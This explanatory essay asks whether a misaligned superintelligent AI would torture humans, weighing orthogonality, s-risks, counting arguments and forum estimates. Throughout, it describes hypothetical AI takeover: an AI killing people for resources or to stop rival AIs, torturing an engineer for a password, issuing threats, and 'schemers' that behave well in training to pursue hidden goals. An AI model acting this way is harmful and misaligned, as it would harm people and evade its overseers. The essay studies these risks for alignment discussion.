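# Does a superintelligent AI have reason to torture humans?

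## What would it mean for an AI to have a reason to torture people?

A superintelligent AI is a hypothetical machine that far exceeds every human at reasoning, planning and acting on its plans. Much of the writing about such machines concerns *misaligned* AI, meaning an AI whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity would want, whether or not it bears anyone ill will. Newcomers often ask whether a misaligned superintelligence might keep people alive and torture them, which would be worse than killing them. The usual short answer is that it would have no reason to, because it would most likely be indifferent to what happens to humans, good or bad. The usual objection is that this answer treats AIs as random draws from all possible minds, although people will build particular AIs for particular purposes.

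Both positions appear in a short exchange on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this debate took place. Under a post by MinibearRex (2012), *The Design Space of Minds in General*, one commenter argued that programs that torture people are a tiny fraction of all the programs a computer could run, so nobody should worry about them without at least a rough estimate of the odds. Another, wedrifid, replied that the size of that fraction has almost nothing to do with the odds, because someone could build a torturing AI on purpose, or through a very small error while trying to build a friendly one. This dispute is about probability, but it is hard to follow without knowing what would count as a reason.

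### Goals, reasons and intelligence

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental reason* is a reason to do something because it serves a further goal. *Orthogonality*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the difference with a person who learns carpentry because she needs a table and a neighbour who learns it because he enjoys the work. Similarly, a sadist hurts people because he likes their pain, while a kidnapper may hurt a hostage only to get the ransom.

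An AI can have goals in this sense without feeling anything. Saying that it "wants" something means that it picks its actions by how much of that thing it expects them to bring about. An AI has a reason to torture people, though not necessarily a justification, if torture would serve one of its final goals. It would act on that reason only if torture served its goals better overall than other uses of the same time, energy and matter. People can imagine some way that almost any act would serve almost any goal, but that doesn't show that the act is the best one available.

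*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), gave the standard account of how goals relate to intelligence. Its *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill can serve any end. His examples are an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and another whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi forever. He allows for some exceptions. A mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal.

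Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, supports the claim with a thought experiment. Suppose rich aliens offered to pay humans a fortune for every paperclip they made. Humans would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and they would remember to eat and do useful science along the way. Filling a world with paperclips therefore takes only ordinary reasoning, and a mind could do that reasoning without being paid, simply because it chooses whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips. According to the book supplement, such a mind could ace a written ethics exam without its answers affecting what it did.

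Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. He is responding to the common view that a truly rational being would see that cruelty is wrong and so refrain from it. His example, taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Perhaps this man is irrational, but he could still be a superb planner.

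The argument works just as well with suffering in place of paperclips. If the aliens paid a competent person to cause pain, that person could work out how to do it, so an AI that causes pain unpaid is also possible. By the same argument, so is a kind AI. Intelligence alone therefore neither prevents cruelty nor causes it.

The orthogonality thesis leaves open how probable each goal is. Bostrom notes that he is describing what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be very hard in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement likewise grants that any given way of making AIs will instil some preferences more easily than others. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, complains that readers go from thinking that intelligence and goals can be combined in any way to thinking that the two are unrelated. In a small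 poll its author ran, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals; in a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options that described mere possibility. The samples are tiny and the wording plainly affected the answers, but there is a real risk that readers will draw conclusions about torture that the thesis does not support, either that a torturing AI is likely because it is possible, or that the chance of one is negligible because torturing designs are a small share of all designs.

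*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis outright, arguing that intelligence and values cannot be separated so neatly because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That is a fair point about organisms, but it offers limited comfort here, since humans evolved a taste for revenge and an AI acquires its values by a different process. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) describes an AI that revises its goals as moving through a space of possible goals until it settles. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if there is one true morality that compels every sufficiently intelligent mind. As a middle position, he suggests there might be a moderate number of resting points, in which case AI designers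 would need to start the AI near a good one. Nobody has shown whether any of those points involves cruelty.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

People discussing AI and torture often conflate four different outcomes. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen to the AI's plan if somebody gave the victims a free and perfect anaesthetic.

Suppose an AI wants to calculate digits of pi and covers the Earth with computers and power stations until nobody can live there. Most warnings about superintelligence describe killing of this kind. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people "tend to die as a side effect". Bostrom adds that humans might be a threat to the AI, in which case it could kill them deliberately. Both are motives for not keeping people alive, and neither requires pain, so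 anaesthetising the victims would not interfere with the AI's aims.

Suffering can also be a by-product. An AI might need vast numbers of digital workers and use a design that happens to suffer because finding a happier one would take time. Factory farming is a familiar parallel, since farmers want cheap meat and have no use for the animals' distress. Here too, an anaesthetic would leave the plan intact, and the AI would have no objection to using one if it required no extra effort. The line between by-product and tool is not always sharp, however. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, point out that pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and that an AI might build pain into its workers for the same purpose, in which case the pain would be part of the plan.

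When an AI hurts an engineer to get a password out of her, her suffering is a means to an end. The plan would fail if she couldn't feel pain. But the AI doesn't value the pain itself, and would stop hurting her once it got the password or found a quicker way in.

Finally, an AI might seek suffering for its own sake, for example if its final goal were that wrongdoers suffer as much as possible. The anaesthetic would defeat that goal, no easier substitute would do, and the AI would not reach a point where it had what it needed and could stop.

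The research literature tends to use coarser categories. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides suffering into three kinds: *incidental*, which is a side effect of somebody's actions; *agential*, which somebody causes on purpose; and *natural*, such as that of wild animals, for which no agent is responsible. "Agential" covers both the engineer and the wrongdoers. It helps to separate them here because an AI that uses pain as a tool, unlike one that values pain, will change its behavior when pain becomes more or less useful to it.

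### Where a reason could come from

Torture in the ordinary sense is deliberate, so an AI with a reason to torture people would have to cause suffering either for its own sake or to achieve another goal. Such a reason could come from only a few sources.

The AI might want suffering for its own sake, even if nobody intended it to. The guide mentions that training could happen to favour vengeful or spiteful dispositions, much as evolution did in humans, and that an attempt to make an AI care about suffering in the right way could go wrong.

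An AI might also torture people because it serves someone who wants them tortured. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence could punish his enemies for as long as he liked. Sotala and Gloor describe a less obvious version, in which well-meaning makers have their AI give every living person a planet or a galaxy to govern without further rules. Some of the owners would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty. In both cases the AI does what its master asks, so making AIs obedient does not remove this danger and could add to it.

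Or suffering might be useful to an AI that does not care about it one way or the other, as with the engineer's password.

The remaining possibility is that the *threat* of suffering is useful. A threat is a plan to harm someone unless they do what the threatener wants, even though carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. A reason to threaten torture is not yet a reason to torture, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, and once a threat has failed, the threatener gains nothing by carrying it out. But Bostrom observes that an agent could adopt a new final goal of keeping its earlier commitments, so that others will believe them. An AI that had done this would have a reason to carry out a failed threat for its own sake, even though it first adopted the goal as a means to something else. Most threats need some contact between the parties, but a few writers have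 also discussed *acausal* threats, which are supposed to work through one agent's reasoning about another, with no signal passing between them. The best-known example is the thought experiment called Roko's basilisk.

People who accept that all of these are possible still differ widely on how likely each one is. In the forum thread *Seeking Estimates for P(Hell)*, one participant thought a torturing AI would most likely come from humans who wanted the worst possible threat against their opponents. Another thought torture was improbable as a means but worth taking more seriously as an end, and suggested a chance above one in a million that it could result from "CEV", Yudkowsky's proposal to have an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. These are guesses, and no calculation supports the figure, but they show that "how likely is AI torture?" contains several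 questions that may have very different answers.

### S-risks, and the people alive now

Writing on this subject often uses the term *s-risk*, short for suffering risk. Sotala and Gloor define it as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. They classify bad outcomes by how many people they affect and how severely. They rank long torture followed by death as one step worse than death for an individual, and what they call a global hellscape as one step worse than extinction for humanity.

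The scale in the definition matters a great deal. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a trillion suffered severely, that star alone would have ten trillion sufferers, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive. Almost all the victims in such a calculation do not exist yet, and most would be software. Philosophers disagree about whether software could suffer.

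Some of that software might resemble people. Bostrom has raised the possibility that an AI would run simulations of humans detailed enough to be conscious, study them, and delete them. He calls this "mind crime", and Sotala and Gloor discuss it under that name. The simulations need not be copies of particular people. Arbital explains that an efficient model might represent many possible people at once and still contain enough person-like computation to be conscious.

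Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability, while the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. These claims differ partly because Sotala and Gloor also count less extreme cases, including any future in which even a small fraction of an enormous population suffers terribly. Several of the routes they describe require only an indifferent AI and software that can feel. The guide also acknowledges that there is no direct evidence for s-risks and that most intelligent agents would want to do other things with the future.

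An estimate of s-risk is therefore a poor guide to what might happen to people alive today. An AI could kill everyone and then run software that suffers for a billion years, which would be an s-risk even though no human was tortured. A dictator with an obedient AI could torture thousands of living people, but this would be far too little suffering to count as an s-risk.

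## Why would most possible misaligned AIs be indifferent to humans?

The best-known statement of the indifference view is in Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". He says people die because they are made of atoms that the AI can use for something else. This view became close to orthodox among people who worried about superintelligence. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a think-tank report for policymakers, wrote that nearly all serious accounts placed the danger in indifference and dismissed spontaneous hostility as fantasy.

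Pieced together from Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's writing, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An AI would torture people for its own sake only if it had a final goal that refers to people, or to suffering, and that favours suffering.
2. Intelligence does not supply such a goal.
3. Of all the final goals an AI could have, only a tiny share refer to people or to suffering at all, and a smaller share favour suffering.
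4. The goal of a misaligned AI is, in effect, an arbitrary draw from those possible goals.
5. A misaligned AI would therefore almost certainly be indifferent to people.

Premise 2 is the orthogonality thesis. Premise 4 often goes unstated, and most of the argument's problems come from it. The argument covers only final goals, so it leaves open whether suffering might be useful to an indifferent AI as a means to some other goal.

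### Picturing AIs as people

Much of the early writing on superintelligence tried to dissuade readers from imagining a machine with a human temperament. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky about the covers of old science fiction magazines, on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and didn't consider whether a giant insect would. People who imagine a superintelligence taking revenge on its makers may be making the same mistake by asking what they would feel in its place.

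Bostrom thinks an AI could be much stranger than an alien. An alien would have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury and its young, and if it came from a social species it might resent freeloaders. An AI wouldn't have to care about any of these. He also thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with anything like human values.

The picture of a "space" of minds comes from Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), the essay that prompted the forum exchange about torturing programs. He asks the reader to imagine a map on which all humans fit into one tiny dot. The region around the dot contains smarter beings who would still be recognisably people. The next region contains everything such beings might grow into, and all other possible minds lie beyond it. He suggests that two AI designs might resemble each other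 less than a human resembles a petunia.

He then considers minds that could be specified in a trillion bits (0s or 1s). There are about 2^1,000,000,000,000 such specifications. Any claim that all minds do something has that many chances to be false, and any claim that at least one mind does something has that many chances to be true. He concludes that nobody should generalise about all possible minds.

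This is a good reason to reject both the claim that every superintelligence would hate humans and the claim that none would. Showing that hatred would be rare requires probabilities, which the map does not include.

### Putting a number on it

Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as software and proves that there are infinitely many of them. This makes "most minds" hard to interpret, because there are infinitely many torturing programs too. Anyone can make another by adding lines that do nothing to an existing one. Comparing the two totals therefore can't show that torturing minds are rare, so Premise 3 needs a *measure*, a rule for how much weight each possible goal gets.

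A common choice is a *simplicity prior*, under which each extra bit needed to describe a possibility halves its probability. One way to derive it is to imagine writing a program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. A particular 10-bit program then has probability 2^-10, or about one in a thousand, and a particular 20-bit program has probability 2^-20, or about one in a million.

Now compare two goals. Suppose it takes *n* bits to write down "make as many paperclips as possible" and *n* + 200 bits to write down "make humans suffer as much as possible", because the second has to specify what a human is and what suffering is. Then the ratio of their probabilities is

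2^-(*n*+200) / 2^-*n* = 2^-200 ≈ 6 × 10^-61.

The length of the paperclip goal cancels out, so only the difference in length between the two goals matters. On these assumptions, the paperclip goal is more than 10^60 times as probable as the cruel goal.

The figure of 200 bits is an illustrative guess, equal to about 25 characters of ordinary computer text. Defining a human being from scratch would take far more, which would make the cruel goal even rarer. But 200 could also be much too high. Suppose the AI already has a million concepts, including "paperclip", "human" and "pain". Picking one of them takes about 20 bits. The cruel goal needs two concepts where the paperclip goal needs one, so it takes about 20 more bits and is about a million times less probable. If the AI has a single ready-made concept of human suffering, the gap could disappear.

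The answer therefore depends on the *description language*, the code used to write down the goals. Switching between two general-purpose languages provably changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. That doesn't help much here, because the translator could easily be longer than 200 bits. Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a long report on whether AIs will deceive the people training them, complains that writers on simplicity are often vague about which kind they mean. If we pick a language in which likely goals have short descriptions, the prior will give sensible answers, but only because we already knew which goals were likely.

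Even if the 200-bit estimate is right, 6 × 10^-61 is the probability of one cruel goal relative to one simple goal, not the probability that an AI will be cruel. There may be a great many cruel goals, with different victims and different kinds of pain, and their probabilities add up. If there were 2^150 of them, each 200 bits longer than the paperclip goal, their combined probability would be 2^-50, or about 10^-15, times that of the paperclip goal. That is still tiny, but about 45 orders of magnitude larger than the original figure.

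Kindness is also extremely rare on this measure, because a goal of making humans happy has to specify both humans and happiness. So people who find the calculation reassuring about torture seldom find it reassuring overall.

### Why an indifferent AI would still kill people

Soares claims that indifferent AIs would kill people, even though humans leave alone plenty of things they are indifferent to. One reason is that an AI that wants as much as possible of almost anything can use more energy, and the largest supply nearby is the sun. If the AI surrounds the sun with collectors, the Earth freezes and people die, even if the AI never attacks them.

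Living things on Earth hold very little energy by comparison, but the AI would use them as well if doing so yielded more energy than it took, and a faster start might let its probes reach galaxies that would otherwise recede out of range. Yudkowsky made this point in economic terms in a list of premises that the economist Caplan (2016) answered one by one, saying that leaving people alive has an opportunity cost.

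The AI would also have to consider that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another with different goals. The second might be a serious competitor even if people were not. Killing everyone is probably easier than monitoring everyone indefinitely while some try to evade it.

Trade would not protect people for long either. Humans keep cows partly because they can't yet turn the matter in a cow into something more useful. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them. A superintelligence could presumably turn the matter in a human body into a better worker, and by assumption it does not like having humans around.

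This reasoning is strongest for an AI that wants an unlimited amount of something. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) contrasts open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, with closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. An AI with only closed-ended goals might not need a resource as large as the sun. The paper calls the argument from misalignment to an AI takeover credible but not established. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical, and says a further argument is needed to show that misalignment would be severe enough to cause a catastrophe. The reasoning also assumes that the AI gives people no weight at all. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has replied that an AI with even very slight concern for people might spare them.

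If an indifferent AI did kill people, it would have no motive to draw the process out. Living people need food, air and warmth, and the AI would have to stop them from interfering. For an AI that wants paperclips, keeping people alive would use resources without any benefit, and inflicting pain would use even more. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) compares killing people or keeping them alive to executing or jailing a criminal, assuming that execution takes fewer resources. The paper adds that an AI would prefer jail only if its makers had already had some success in giving it human values. Eden makes a similar point about the film *The Matrix*, in which machines farm people for electricity. He estimates that a human body generates about as much electricity as a potato, and potatoes take far fewer resources to farm.

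Deaths caused by an indifferent AI could still be painful. The AI would not use resources either to hurt people or to be gentle with them, and freezing or starving is unpleasant. Indifference does make prolonged suffering unlikely if the AI would have to use resources to maintain it.

### Is counting goals evidence of anything?

All of the figures above rely on premise 4, the assumption that an AI's goal is something like a random draw. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges traces this assumption from the 2008 map of minds to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. He compares it to the creationist argument that a working protein could never arise because nearly all sequences of amino acids are useless, which ignores that natural selection keeps what works. Gyges concedes that the map might be meant only to show what is possible, but quotes a later text that discusses a superintelligence with "a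 randomly generated utility function", meaning a randomly chosen goal.

Another critique of the book, *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, objects that its central claims make no testable predictions. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) tests the form of the argument, though not its conclusion. It disputes the claim that training will probably produce *schemers*, AIs that behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later, because many more goals would lead an AI to scheme than would lead it to be honest. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic.

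Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^99,999,008 ways to fill in the answers to the problems the network has not seen. Practically all of them are gibberish. If training had picked one at random, the network would have failed on nearly every new problem, but it learned to add. Networks are also capable of learning gibberish. Tom Goldstein's group, whose work Belrose and Pope cite, deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on others. Many of these were close to the good networks that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training did not produce them.

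Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, a rule unrelated to indifferent AIs, which says to give all outcomes equal probability if you have no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how you divide up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If you draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle with its corners on the edge, then draw a random straight line across the circle, the probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you choose the line. Choosing its two endpoints at random gives 1/3. Choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the line through it at a right angle to the radius gives 1/2. Choosing the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc gives 1/4. Similarly, a "random goal" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the goal is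 chosen.

Defenders of counting say that the arithmetic example should be done by counting programs, not answers. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher commenting on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, wrote that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin", because a simple program leaves more bits free to take any value. Suppose a network has one megabyte of memory, or 8 million bits. If a table of memorised answers fills half of it, the other 4 million bits can be anything, so there are 2^4,000,000 versions of that network. If a general rule for addition fills only a tenth, there are far more versions, 2^7,200,000. Counting programs therefore predicts that the network will learn to add.

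This reply defends the arithmetic example, but it changes the argument. Another commenter, Zack Davis, asked why the number of possibilities still matters once they are weighted by simplicity. Counting works for a lottery, because every ticket has the same chance. But if a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, one can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6, even though almost all possible guesses are wrong. He also cites an AI trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to run right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, although astronomically many bizarre rules would also have fitted those levels.

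A commenter replied to him that everybody needs some measure, and that most goals differ from human values on every reasonable measure the commenter could define. In a similar exchange under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, its author answered with an example from biology. Only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author thinks counting gives some evidence, but that it should count for less the further it gets from how people actually train AIs. That seems about right, because a count can set a starting guess when nobody knows anything about the process, and people know a fair amount about how AIs are trained.

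Most of this dispute is about whether AIs will be dangerous, but it also affects the torture question. Anyone who dismisses AI torture because cruel goals are a tiny share of all goals is using a counting argument. They then have to explain why the same argument does not make kind AIs just as improbable. People who reject counting arguments need a different reason to dismiss torture, though rejecting them does not make torture likely.

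Premises 1 and 2 don't depend on a measure, so anyone who expects an AI to hate people still has to explain how it would acquire a goal that refers to them. There is no good explanation if the goal is drawn at random. But Gyges points out that if an AI is trained on a vast amount of human writing, keeping humans out of its goals would be harder than getting them in.

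## Does it matter what most possible AIs are like, or only those likely to be built?

A goal can be extremely rare among all possible goals and still be common among real AIs, if something about the way people build AIs tends to produce it. The counting argument treats an AI's goal as a draw from all possible goals, but real AIs come from projects that each have a purpose, a budget and a method.

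In the 2012 discussion under MinibearRex's post, Shmi, a commenter who had dismissed torturing programs as a tiny fraction of the total, compared the fear of them to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. wedrifid replied that a torturing AI "isn't the sort of thing that is just randomly selected". We can't infer from the fraction of possible programs that torture how often people would build one, on purpose or by mistake.

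Another participant, stcredzero, wanted to know about the AIs that people could practically invent in the near future. A few tens of thousands of researchers will only produce a limited number of designs, though these might be spread over a large region of the map. Maelin replied that it would be interesting to know how much those designs overlap with the minds that evolution could produce, but could think of no compelling argument either way.

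Yudkowsky's original essay, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, calls it a trick question to ask what "AIs" will do, because AIs are not a natural class like humans, who share a brain architecture. The objection is compatible with this, since AIs that a handful of companies build with similar methods and data might well form a natural class even if all possible AIs do not.

### Random potshots

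A commenter in a later forum discussion called the counting argument the "random potshot" version of the orthogonality thesis, in which every possible mind is equally likely to be built. The commenter thought this unrealistic, because developers are trying to duplicate human abilities and can only build what their tools allow.

A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that people who think disaster is likely are relying on the claim that a typical AI made by humans will not have recognisably human values, which is stronger than the orthogonality thesis. That claim is at least about the relevant AIs, the ones people are likely to build, but it needs evidence about how people build them.

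One defender of the random reading gave a reasonable reply in the form of a thought experiment. Suppose an all-powerful AI writes a constitution for the Earth by generating every possible text of 10,000 English words, discarding those that make no sense or could not pass for a constitution, and picking one of the rest at random. Few people would want to live under it. A critic made the usual objection that the result depends entirely on how the AI picks. The defender replied that chance enters real AI development in several ways, including the rule of thumb that developers use in place of a definition of "friendly", the particular texts they train on, and the bugs in their code. Companies build calculators in many different ways, but they all give 4 for 2 + 2 because their makers know what they are doing. The defender doubts that AI developers know what they are doing in that sense.

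This is a better argument than counting possible AIs, because it takes into account what developers are aiming for. Its conclusion depends on how much control that aim gives them over the result.

### Adding up the routes

The objection can be written as a sum. Call each way that an AI could come to have its goals a *route*. Then

P(torture) = Σ P(route) × P(torture | route).

P(route) is how often AIs come about by a given route, and P(torture | route) is the probability that an AI produced by that route would torture people. The Σ means that we multiply the two numbers for each route and add the results. The routes must not overlap, and together they must cover every case.

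Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all AIs have goals that nobody managed to control, and that each of these has a 10^-60 chance of torturing people, about what the simplicity prior gave for a single cruel goal. Suppose also that one AI in a hundred is a *near miss*, an attempt to give an AI human values that almost succeeds but goes wrong in a way that matters, and that one near miss in a thousand tortures people. For simplicity, we assume that the remaining AIs never do.

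| Route | Share of AIs | Chance of torture | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaimed goals | 0.5 | 10^-60 | 5 × 10^-61 |
| Near miss | 0.01 | 10^-3 | 10^-5 |
| Everything else | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

The total is about 1 in 100,000. Almost all of it comes from the near misses, even though unaimed AIs are fifty times as common in this example.

The total also barely depends on the number that the counting argument is meant to establish. If 10^-60 is too low by a factor of 10^50, unaimed AIs contribute 5 × 10^-11, and the total is still about 10^-5. But if only one near miss in a million leads to torture, the total falls a thousandfold, to 10^-8. Adding another route can also change the total substantially. Suppose that one AI in 10,000 belongs to somebody who wants people tortured, and that such an AI complies half the time. That contributes 5 × 10^-5, five times as much as the near misses. The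 first row of the table therefore deserves very little of the time spent estimating the risk.

The first row has a further problem. The figure of 10^-60 is only as reliable as the theory that produced it, and nobody can be that sure of a theory. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the simplicity prior is a bad guide to unaimed AIs, and that if so, one in a million of them would be cruel. This possibility alone contributes 5 × 10^-10, which is still small but about 10^51 times larger than the contribution in the table. In a forum argument about whether to ignore tiny probabilities, one participant tested such claims by asking whether he could make a million statements of the same type and be wrong about only one. He thought that would be hard, and a probability of 10^-60 would require being wrong about only one in 10^60.

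The sum also doesn't specify which AIs to count. A cruel AI that never gains power can do little harm, so the shares should refer to the AI or AIs that end up in control. If many AIs become powerful, the risks add up. If a thousand AIs each had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of being a torturer, there would be about a 1% chance that at least one was. These chances would probably not be independent, though, since AIs from the same few companies could easily share the same faults.

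So the objection succeeds against the claim that torture must be improbable because cruel goals are rare. Almost no arrangement of steel parts is a working rifle, yet many rifles exist because people want them. Rifles that blow up in the user's hands are just as rare among arrangements of steel, and they exist because people made mistakes while trying to make good rifles.

The objection does not show that torture is likely. Every number that matters in the table is made up, and other made-up numbers would give a total of one in ten or one in a trillion. wedrifid gave two ways a torturing AI could come about but did not say how often either would happen.

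### How much does the developers' aim help?

Most developers do not want to build a cruel AI, so cruelty should be less common among real AIs than among AIs picked at random from the same region of possible designs. One participant in an older forum discussion argued that people put human values into artefacts all the time. Air bags reflect the wish to survive a car crash, and planed wood reflects the wish to avoid splinters. Another participant agreed, but only for values that people think of explicitly or that the product needs in order to work. Human values as a whole are much harder to pass on, because hardly anyone can write down a recognisable account of what people care about.

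Developers seem likely to build AIs that don't torture people, because the requirement is easy to state, almost everyone agrees with it, and a company that sold a sadistic product would soon face complaints. It may be much easier to build an AI that doesn't seek human pain than one that gets all of human ethics right.

The commenter's opponent in the "random potshot" exchange objected that developers grow modern AIs rather than build them, using a process they do not fully understand, and steer the outward behaviour in the hope that the right kind of mind lies behind it. The first commenter answered that nobody fully understands any complicated software, and that engineers can learn about such systems by experiment. The opponent replied that somebody understands each part of ordinary software, so those people could eventually write out a full explanation together, whereas for AI the field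 is perhaps not even a tenth of the way there. The two also disagreed about whether developers would get a second try with a superintelligence. Developers' good intentions count for more if they would, because they could then find a cruel tendency and correct it. A later section describes experiments on language models that bear on how well the steering currently works.

Nor do most developers' good intentions help in cases like that of the dictator with an obedient AI.

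Another reason for doubt is that even an AI with some connection to human values is unlikely to aim at human suffering. To do so, it would have to care about something specific to humans, and one forum commenter argued that this would take some of the same structure that a well-aligned AI needs. A developer who fails completely is therefore unlikely to produce a torturer by accident. The danger would come mostly from projects that nearly succeed, and even there most mistakes might lead to something other than torture. Whether one near miss in a thousand or one in a billion would produce a torturer depends on what such mistakes look like, which the next section discusses.

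Training an AI on human data need not give it a goal that requires people, even if the goal started out being about them. Another forum commenter argued against starting from ignorance about an AI's goals, because people will try to give AIs goals and those goals will very likely involve humans somehow. When current AI systems go wrong, they typically pursue something that went along with success in training, and seldom something wholly unrelated to it. But an AI trained to make people smile might end up wanting to cover the planet with microscopic smiley faces, which would not require any people.

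In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research writes that a misaligned AI might end up with preferences about humans in particular, because humans are so prominent in its training. He doesn't think this is likely, and he expects that an AI that thought its preferences over would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people alive now. A commenter suggested some goals that an AI might pursue on Earth at the expense of everyone living there: growing the economy, saving the ecosystem, curing cancer, maximising obedience to the law, or creating plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. An AI could permanently end cancer, for example, by killing everything that can get it. These goals all clearly come from human concerns, but none of them requires anyone to be in pain.

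These replies justify a lower estimate of the probability of torture by AIs trained on human data, but they don't bring it back down to 10^-60. An AI that has learned a lot about people, and whose goals come from tasks involving people, is more likely to end up with a goal about human suffering than a randomly generated program is. Nobody has found a good way to estimate how much more likely.

### Estimates of extreme suffering

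People have given estimates anyway, nearly all of them informal and for different events. When Shmi asked for the odds of anyone torturing simulated people, DanielLC put them near 100% and hoped that euphoric simulations would be more common. In the same thread, MinibearRex regarded the most extreme torture scenarios as thought experiments that were not going to happen. Another participant asked whether anyone had formally specified a tortured mind, since it is hard to give the probability of something undefined.

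Christiano gave the clearest estimate relative to extinction in a discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks*, the text of a 2017 talk by Max Daniel. One reader had suggested that an s-risk could be over a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less probable, so perhaps everybody should work on s-risks. Christiano disagreed. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction and that the available ways of reducing them were perhaps 10 times less effective. He also rejected the factor of a million, because he thought it didn't properly account for uncertainty about how bad suffering is compared with how good a happy future could be.

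Christiano did not derive the 100 from anything, but he said he was thinking of "optimized suffering", meaning suffering that an agent deliberately makes as great as possible. He thought most of the scenarios in the talk were unlikely to lead to it. Only two of the causes made sense to him, conflict and a category labelled with just question marks. Sotala and Gloor called s-risks about as probable as extinction, but they used a much broader definition, which includes suffering that an indifferent AI causes as a by-product. The two estimates are therefore closer than they look, and Christiano's is more relevant to torture.

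If conflict is the main cause, the estimate depends heavily on whether there will be several powerful AIs. A critic of the talk thought this improbable, because the first superintelligence would probably take control before it had any rivals. Sotala was not so sure. He pointed out that humans are superintelligent by chimpanzee standards and still live in a world with many competing powers. A forum essay arguing for more work on s-risks put the probability of an s-risk at about a tenth of the probability of a takeoff with several competing AIs, but described this as a wild guess.

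David Althaus gave a reason for a higher estimate in the same discussion of Daniel's talk. He argued that a very good future needs many things to go right together, while a terrible one can come about in several ways, such as through sadistic programmers, a totalitarian government or a failed attempt at alignment. Each extra route does add to the total probability, but the total can still be small even with many routes. He also quoted an argument that more arrangements of matter involve severe suffering than involve anything people would value highly, so suffering is more likely to arise by accident. This counting argument has the same weakness as the one about minds.

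Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has estimated the probability that a programming error makes an AI pursue the exact opposite of what people value. His first estimate was about 1 in 3,000, which he lowered to about 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten, in response to another participant's arguments. His main evidence was that a small-scale error of this kind had already happened at OpenAI. He expected people to be more careful in future, but thought this would reduce the probability by only about a factor of ten. His opponent agreed that the error would happen again but did not expect it to have a large effect on the world. The estimate is based on a real event, but a bug that somebody notices and fixes is very different from one that survives into a superintelligence.

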